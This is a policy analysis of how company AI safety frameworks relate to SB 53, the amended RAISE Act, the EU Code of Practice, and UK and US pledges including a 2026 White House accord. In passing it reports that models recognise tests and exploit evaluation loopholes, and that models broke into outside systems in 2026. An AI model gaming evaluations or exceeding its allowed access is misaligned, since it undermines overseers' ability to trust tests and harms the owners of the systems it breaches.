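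*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length in its analysis of SB 53. The report called for developers to be open about the risks they find, the safeguards they use and their reasons for thinking a model safe, and it cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what companies may hide. It also advised policymakers to concentrate on dangers beyond those of older tools such as search engines. Anthropic's RSP had used much the same baseline in 2023, but the comparison is obvious, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the report borrowed it.

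The group's passage on whistleblowers is more closely connected to the frameworks. Existing protections often cover only reports of illegal acts, and the group pointed out that a company might release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggested that lawmakers consider broader protections. SB 53 went further and made it illegal for the largest developers to depart from their frameworks.

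Wiener had introduced the bill in January, so the group's report cannot have prompted it, but lawmakers amended the bill to follow the report's advice. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one amendment required yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

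By September, lawmakers had removed the audits to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the yearly revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. They renamed the required document from "safety and security protocol", the term SB 1047 had used, to "frontier AI framework". Meta already used that title for its own document, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

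A shared name is weak evidence of influence, but the law also refers directly to company frameworks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's finding that major developers had made voluntary frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature also found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public, and concluded that the state needs mandatory reporting.

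This finding is good evidence for the stepping-stone claim, because a legislature cited both the companies' practice and its gaps as reasons to pass a law. Sponsors write such findings partly to win votes, though, and Wiener had used the same argument for SB 1047. The finding therefore shows that the frameworks helped make the case for SB 53, but not that the bill would have failed without them.

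### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten topics.

Several of the topics correspond to parts of an if-then commitment. The developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, and applies safeguards depending on the results. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of using a model internally.

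SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself, but it does not require a promise to delay. Most of the frameworks METR compared in December 2025 went further and stated conditions for halting deployment and development. The law therefore requires less than most companies with frameworks had already written down on the part of an if-then commitment that is most burdensome for a company.

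The duty to comply partly makes up for this. If a developer has promised in its framework to pause, it has to do so or face a penalty, as long as the promise remains there.

SB 53 allows a developer to remove an if-then commitment from its framework. The developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The Seoul commitments had a similar rule.

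Suppose a framework says that the company will not release a model until outside experts have tried and failed to get weapons advice from it. A week before the launch, the experts succeed. Releasing the model would then break the law. But the company could rewrite the framework to say that the advice must be "difficult" to obtain, release the model, and publish its reasons for the change within the 30 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would not cover an honest but weak reason.

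The developer also chooses the thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set how likely such an incident must be before the developer has to act. A developer could set a tripwire at a 50 percent chance of a novice succeeding, rather than the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example, and still comply.

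SB 53 prescribes no safeguard for the model itself beyond its duties to disclose and to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

The law also imposes duties beyond enforcing the frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and give those who do so monthly updates.

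Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

### New York's stricter bill and its replacement

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

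New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act nine months after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so the veto had evidently not persuaded every lawmaker that prescribing safeguards was futile. The New York bill was close to SB 1047, although ASIS International noted that it did not require a means of shutting models down.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memorandum, which says she signed "on the basis of this agreement". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act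 for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. The new text has the same ten topics, the same rule for revising a framework, and nearly the same finding that frameworks are an industry best practice. In this case the shared wording does show influence, because Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework".

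New York's amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order. They also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is a fair description of the transparency requirements, but the original bill also prescribed a safeguard.

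New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which would make it harder to comply using the kind of vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without telling the state who owns it and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The state can penalize a company for operating a model without the required paperwork, but it cannot penalize a company because its model is too dangerous to operate.

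The most important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write implementing rules, consider further reporting requirements and recommend legislative changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The office could demand much more information from developers, but the law does not clearly give it power to set safety standards for models.

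### The European Code

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first if-then commitments. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The commitments therefore cannot explain why the EU began to legislate, although they could have influenced how it carried out the law.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act prescribes these safeguards in very broad terms, and the Code of Practice explains one way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the Code, but they must then show that they comply with the Act by other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

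The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, begins with a promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework must set out tiers of risk, the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This resembles Anthropic's safety levels and the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with the forecast added.

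The Code requires a company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The Future of Life Institute summarizes a further measure as requiring companies to base "go/no-go decisions" on the result. The Code thus includes the conditional delay that SB 53 leaves out.

Under the Code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them. This partly addresses Campos's 2023 complaint that RSPs never defined an acceptable level of risk. It does not meet his demand for an independent estimate of whether the company's level is safe.

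A signatory can revise its framework, but the new version must still be at least state of the art. The company must record what it changed and why, and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. In the example of the failed weapons test, the company would have to defend its weaker test to a regulator that could disagree. This gives the Code more force than either state law, if the AI Office has the staff to question what companies tell it.

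In a statement published with the chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting said that the AI Office needed many more skilled technical staff. They supported a proposal for the office to have 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 in total to carry out the Act. They expected the chapter's duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The Code's drafters worked for nine months and took comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. Their statement does not name any company's framework as a model, so the evidence of influence is weaker than in California. Still, the Code's structure is so similar to that of the frameworks that the drafters very probably drew on them. The Code also had some influence on company frameworks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued framework versions within eleven weeks of the Code's publication, according to dates from the Future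 of Life Institute. METR (2025) also published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing frameworks.

### The legal texts compared

SB 1047 appears first because it shows what California's legislature had been willing to require before the other three.

| | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU Code and AI Act |
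|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| **Main duties apply to** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
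| **Disclosure duty** | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, to the AI Office |
| **Duty to comply with own framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| **Prescribed safeguard** | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None for the model | None for the model | Broad duties to mitigate systemic risk and secure the model |
| **Who sets danger thresholds** | Developer, but a court could judge its care | Developer | Developer | Developer, with a justification |
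| **Weakening a framework** | A court could count a weak protocol against the developer | Allowed, with a published reason within 30 days | Same as SB 53 | Allowed only if the framework stays state of the art |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly audits from 2026 | Developer describes its own use of third parties | Same as SB 53 | Code provides for independent evaluations |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Two days for the worst disruption of infrastructure, longer for other harms |
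| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of the cost of training computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than California's law. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California could fine it $1 million for each violation.

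Neither state law protects a developer from lawsuits in return for publishing a framework. Both add their duties to those in existing law, so a victim could still sue for negligence. New York's amendment widened the law in one respect. Under the original bill, harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the harm was a "probable consequence" of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment dropped both tests.

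### What developers asked for

Anthropic told California lawmakers in a letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". In the letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. It also praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt.

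Anthropic argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. By this argument, a law that only requires what companies already do can still be worth having, because it makes it harder for them to do less later. SB 53 does this for disclosure by requiring developers to keep publishing a framework. It does much less to protect the safeguards, which a developer can weaken by revising the framework.

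SB 53 gave Anthropic what it had failed to get in 2024 on incident deadlines, cloud companies and contractors. The law also has the basic design that Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047. Developers must have a protocol, but they choose its contents.

Anthropic's proposal was stricter than SB 53 in one way, because it included liability for developers whose poor protocols contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 has no such rule, so a court would have to rely on existing law. Others also wanted a milder bill, and Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from that of the trade groups and the governor. But the law California passed was weaker than the one Anthropic, its most supportive large developer, had said it could accept.

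In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is backed by the AI Act, but an agreement with a federal agency could be entirely voluntary, in which case a company's promise would have replaced a state law. This is the clearest case of a developer seeking what the substitution claim predicts, although OpenAI presented its request as a way to keep rules consistent across governments.

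Lawmakers did not grant the request in that form. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. New York copied the rule and also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report.

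Trade groups continued to object after the September amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the law should cover small developers of dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's working group had also cautioned against defining the law's scope by company size. Lawmakers kept the revenue threshold despite this advice.

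Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters, and none was on the list of opponents, which consisted of business groups. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta had its own framework, so making voluntary commitments did not lead every company to accept similar official rules.

### Whether the frameworks held the laws down

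The anchoring claim is largely right about the two state laws. Both require frameworks but let developers set and revise the thresholds and safeguards. They require less on conditions for delay than most published frameworks contained. They go beyond earlier company practice mainly in their reporting requirements and employee protections, and they also require any large developer that had no framework to publish one.

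The claim fits Europe less well. The Code borrows the form of a company framework, but the Act backs it with a legal duty to mitigate risk, and a regulator can reject a company's account of how it meets that duty. Europe began drafting the Act before the frameworks existed, which may be why it used them to fill in the details rather than to decide how far the law should go.

It is harder to show that the frameworks weakened the state laws. The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models after the leading companies had published their frameworks. If the frameworks had limited what lawmakers thought possible, neither ban should have passed. One governor vetoed the ban, and the other negotiated a replacement for it.

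Industry pressure and the governors' worries about innovation would probably have weakened these bills whether or not frameworks existed. But the frameworks offered an obvious compromise. A governor who rejected a strict bill but still wanted to sign something could turn to a practice that leading companies had already accepted. Without the frameworks, Newsom might have signed a tougher law in 2025 or no law at all. No law seems more likely, since he had already vetoed a tougher bill.

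Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states, and within three months Hochul had used it as a compromise to replace a stricter bill in New York. This precedent may matter more in future than the companies' documents, because a state that wants to go further now has to explain why it needs different rules from California and New York.

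### The case for leaving the content to developers

The main defence of this approach, which Karnofsky gave in 2024, is that tests may go out of date too quickly for a legislature to choose them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A statute that prescribed the best test of 2024 might now require companies to run one that their models could recognize as a test.

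This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but legislatures have other ways to keep rules up to date. They can let a regulator revise the rules, as SB 1047 would have done through its Board of Frontier Models. The European drafters asked for regular reviews of the Code, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. SB 53 has a weaker arrangement. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to assess whether developers' safeguards are good enough.

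China shows that a state can write detailed standards for AI models. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese standard from April 2025 that covers 31 categories of risk and sets criteria for testing models before release. Compliance is recommended rather than compulsory, but it helps companies meet binding rules that require a security assessment. But these rules mostly concern content, discrimination and security, and it is easier to test whether a chatbot produces banned text than whether it could help a novice make a weapon. For catastrophic risks, Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to maintain frameworks much like those in California and Europe.

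Leaving the content to developers makes most sense if the government learns from what they disclose and tightens the rules later, as the stepping-stone claim predicts it will. The laws are too new to provide much evidence of whether this happens. New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The Commission's power to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls began only in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

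Starting 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, and the state's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymous and combine reports from all companies, so legislators may be able to use them to judge whether the law needs tightening, but the public won't be able to see which developers broke their own rules.

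## Where governments accepted pledges while bills waited

If pledges take the place of law, the effect should be easiest to see where governments had received or been offered pledges while lawmakers were considering binding rules. The US government was in that position in 2023 and again in 2026. The European Union had to choose between codes of conduct and binding rules in late 2023, and Britain has put off the same choice since that autumn.

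| Case | What companies promised | Binding rules under discussion | Who called them unnecessary or premature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, 2023 to 2025** | General promises on testing, security and openness | Licensing and testing proposals in Congress | Supporters of a ban on state AI laws, who seldom cited the pledges | No federal statute, and no ban on state laws |
| **EU, 2023** | Nothing new; three governments proposed codes of conduct | Rules for foundation models in the AI Act | France, Germany and Italy | The Act kept binding rules and added a code |
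| **UK, from 2023** | Access for government testers, and if-then commitments | A promised law on the most powerful models | The Conservative government until 2024 | Labour promised a law, then postponed it |
| **US, 2026** | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill and a separate bipartisan draft | President Trump and Speaker Johnson came closest | One senator blocked the Warner bill; the bipartisan talks had already stalled |

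### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test their models, guard unreleased weights, share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

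The companies wrote that they intended their pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration said it would also seek bipartisan legislation. Both therefore presented the pledges as a step toward legislation, which is the simplest form of the stepping-stone claim.

Congress had several proposals to work with, but none led to a statute on frontier AI. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. A bipartisan Senate group issued 31 pages of principles in May 2024, and a House task force finished a report that December.

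House Speaker Mike Johnson later gave two reasons why AI bills had stalled, in remarks that his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He said that consensus in Congress had been "elusive" and that the technology had moved so fast that much of the 2024 work was now obsolete. Neither reason involves the pledges. Johnson prefers voluntary measures, so it suits him to say that Congress tried and failed, but his account fits the slow progress of those years.

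The interim measures were also easy to undo. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress never put that requirement into a statute, so President Trump could cancel the order on his first day in office. Even if the pledges did not delay a federal law, they left little in place after the administration that had collected them was gone.

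### The drive to override state laws

By 2025 the main fight in Congress was over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Jeff Merkley, in *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), complained that the people who wrote it offered no plan of their own to deal with AI's risks. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a version that used access to $500 million of AI infrastructure money as leverage over the states.

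A ban like this, with no federal rules behind it, would have left the companies' own commitments as the main check on the most capable models. Its supporters did not defend it by pointing to those commitments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the US Chamber of Commerce said that a patchwork of state rules would hit small businesses hardest. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the ban a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. Rinehart was arguing that law was premature, which does not depend on companies having made any commitments.

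The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, and the White House later wanted Congress to try again (Insurance Journal, 2025). The vote margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, failed. Still, an alliance of Democrats and conservative Republicans had clearly refused to set aside state law without replacing it.

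Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. Mueller's *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, still hoped for a bipartisan bill that year. A week after the framework's launch, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described Republicans as divided over AI's effects on voters and children. By June, another Trump order had complicated the talks, and Semafor wrote that a deal was hard to imagine.

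Disagreement over preemption, rather than companies' pledges, may explain why there is no federal law. Many Republicans would accept federal standards only if they displaced state laws, while many Democrats would give up state laws only for strong federal standards. They can fail to agree for years without either side believing that companies' promises are good enough.

### Europe's dispute over codes of conduct

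In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties to the draft AI Act for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build applications. In November, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed those duties.

The three governments argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a model card describing each model's capabilities and limits. The EU would impose no penalties at first, but could introduce them later if companies broke the code. This is the most explicit proposal in any of the four cases to replace a forthcoming binding rule with self-regulation.

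Industrial policy explains much of why these governments accepted pledges. France and Germany hoped that their young AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American ones, and both companies lobbied against strict rules. The governments had little record of kept promises to rely on. The G7 countries had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI only three weeks earlier, and Anthropic was still the only company with a published set of if-then commitments.

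The proposal failed. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the deal of 8 December 2023 included them, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The codes remained in a lesser role, as one way for companies to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

One likely reason is that the three governments could not get what they wanted by delaying. The rules on foundation models were one chapter in a long Act that most member states wanted. Parliament had to consent to the whole Act, and European elections the following June set a deadline, so blocking the chapter meant risking the rest. In the US Congress, opponents of a bill usually need only prevent a vote. An equally good pledge can therefore do more to stop a law in the US than in the EU, because a legislator looking for a reason to do nothing gets his way when talks break down.

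### Britain's postponed bill

Britain is the case most closely connected to if-then commitments. In March 2023, before any company had published such a commitment, the Conservative government decided against new AI legislation for the time being and asked existing regulators to apply general principles. That October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

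The UK government asked companies for promises instead of legislating. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it invited the leading developers to publish safety policies, including their plans for scaling up models responsibly. Several developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release. Companies made the Seoul commitments six months later.

In February 2024, Conservative ministers wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks and go out of date. Karnofsky made nearly the same argument that September. The voluntary commitments gave ministers something to do while they waited to legislate, but can't have produced this view, because the Conservatives held it before the commitments existed.

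In February 2024 Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory one that required companies to share their results. Labour then promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, the new government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its program, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. That November Kyle, by then technology secretary, said a bill would come the following year.

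A party had pointed to the weakness of an existing voluntary arrangement and promised to write it into law, which looked like a step toward binding regulation. But by the end of 2025 the government had published no draft bill. The *Guardian* reported in February that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they now wanted a broader one that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year.

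Companies' promises may have made it easier to delay the bill, though neither reported reason for the delay was that the promises had made a law unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute could already test many new models before release, so ministers could postpone the bill without losing that access. A government without access would have had a stronger reason to legislate.

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies made more promises by signing the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III had held at the Scottish house two months earlier. They include making models "safe, honest and transparent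 by design" and keeping people in control of AI systems. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

A few days earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had warned that AI was reaching a "tipping point" and called for global cooperation. Neither his speech nor the principles created the duties Labour promised in 2024. The principles set no tripwire and no condition for delay, so they commit a developer to less than the frameworks most of the signers had published years before.

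### The White House Accord of 2026

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems, and several chief executives publicly called for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Some of the companies were now part of the public campaign for a law, whereas companies in the economic models usually volunteer measures to stop such a campaign.

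Congressional leaders were unwilling to act well before anyone signed an accord. On 13 September, Johnson said lawmakers had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats unsuccessfully asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

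On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord has four layers of checks:

- internal controls, with which each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal safety team with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems
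- evaluation by outside parties
- an independent committee at board level that reviews reports on how well the controls work

The accord goes further than California's SB 53 on outside evaluation, since SB 53 makes a developer describe its use of outside evaluators but doesn't require it to use any. However, California can fine a company that departs from its own framework, while the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

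Trump's remarks that day raised doubts about how seriously he took the outside checks. He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is what an outside evaluator has to do. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive the public and so is the agency most likely to pursue one for breaking a public promise.

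The signers of the 2026 text agreed that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies that made promises in 2023 had said those promises would last until regulation replaced them. The 2026 wording is weaker because it treats regulation as only a possibility, and it would codify only "these steps". A law limited to those steps would fit the anchoring claim.

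The signers and the president's advisers described the accord differently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start, and Zuckerberg added that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu read as declaring the job done. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. The people who treated this pledge as an alternative to law were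 mostly in government, while at least two of the companies that signed it asked for it not to be seen that way.

### Why the Warner bill failed

Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier model developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

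The bill therefore went well beyond both SB 53 and the accord, with prescribed safeguards that a federal board would write.

Cruz objected, and the bill failed. Roll Call reported that he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", presented AI as a race with China, and warned Congress against legislating hastily or behind closed doors. He added that he was still working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

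The accord is not among these grounds. It would have been hard for Cruz to cite its terms, because the White House had not yet released them. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) still described the pact as unreleased late that afternoon, after Johnson and Trump had left the meeting.

Cruz's own talks had also stalled before the accord existed. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far a safety bill should go. Before dawn on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said the lack of agreement frustrated him.

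Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, so the defeat doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz seems to object readily. The next day he also objected to block a bill unrelated to the accord, Blackburn's proposal to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

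Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill and expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Legislation was unlikely before November in any case, so by then the accord could have set back supporters of a law by a few weeks at most.

Johnson is better evidence for the substitution claim than Cruz. In an interview that morning, quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026), he said of the coming guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary", and added that the companies could see "the handwriting on the wall". A few hours later he presented the accord to reporters and promised that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but he did not commit to a bill.

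Johnson's morning remark fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which the threat of a law prompts companies to act. His conduct resembles that of the waiting regulator in Egorov and Harstad's model. He said that he had urged the meeting for weeks. He opposed quick legislation, wanted a voluntary arrangement, and helped to bring one about, so the pledge did not persuade him to abandon a plan to legislate.

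Other senators drew different conclusions from the companies' efforts. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of the Warner bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke for the bill while acknowledging that some companies had taken steps to reduce the risks. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested finding out what "self-imposed regs" the industry could accept and basing a certification on them, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. His suggestion resembles the middle stage of Karnofsky's plan, and it also comes close to letting the industry set the limits of its own regulation.

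### Whether pledges and missing laws share a cause

Governments that don't want to regulate have good reason to ask for pledges, which give them something to announce without antagonizing the companies. If this reluctance leads to both the pledge and the lack of a law, the two will appear together even when the pledge has no effect on legislation.

The order of events points that way. Britain's Conservatives had decided against legislation months before Bletchley Park. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation two weeks before the accord. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes to protect their developers. In the fourth case, the Biden administration wanted a law as well as pledges, but Congress failed to agree on one.

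A pledge can still matter to a government that was already reluctant to regulate, because it makes inaction easier to defend. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." That was a weak defense after a month of hacking incidents, and it would have been weaker without a signed document to show. How much a pledge helps depends on how many people accept it as a reason not to act. Senators and some of the signers kept demanding a law.

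The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues might have suggested otherwise, since near-universal pledges reduced support for a law the most, and all the leading American developers signed the accord. But participants in the experiments had no reason to doubt that the companies would keep their pledges. The accord came from companies whose models had just broken into other people's systems, which gave people grounds for the kind of distrust that keeps the campaign for a law going in the earlier worked example.

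Most of this evidence concerns generic pledges, in which a company states what it will do in general. The 2023 White House commitments, the accord and the Dumfries House Principles are all of this type. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to hold back a model that reaches a particular capability.

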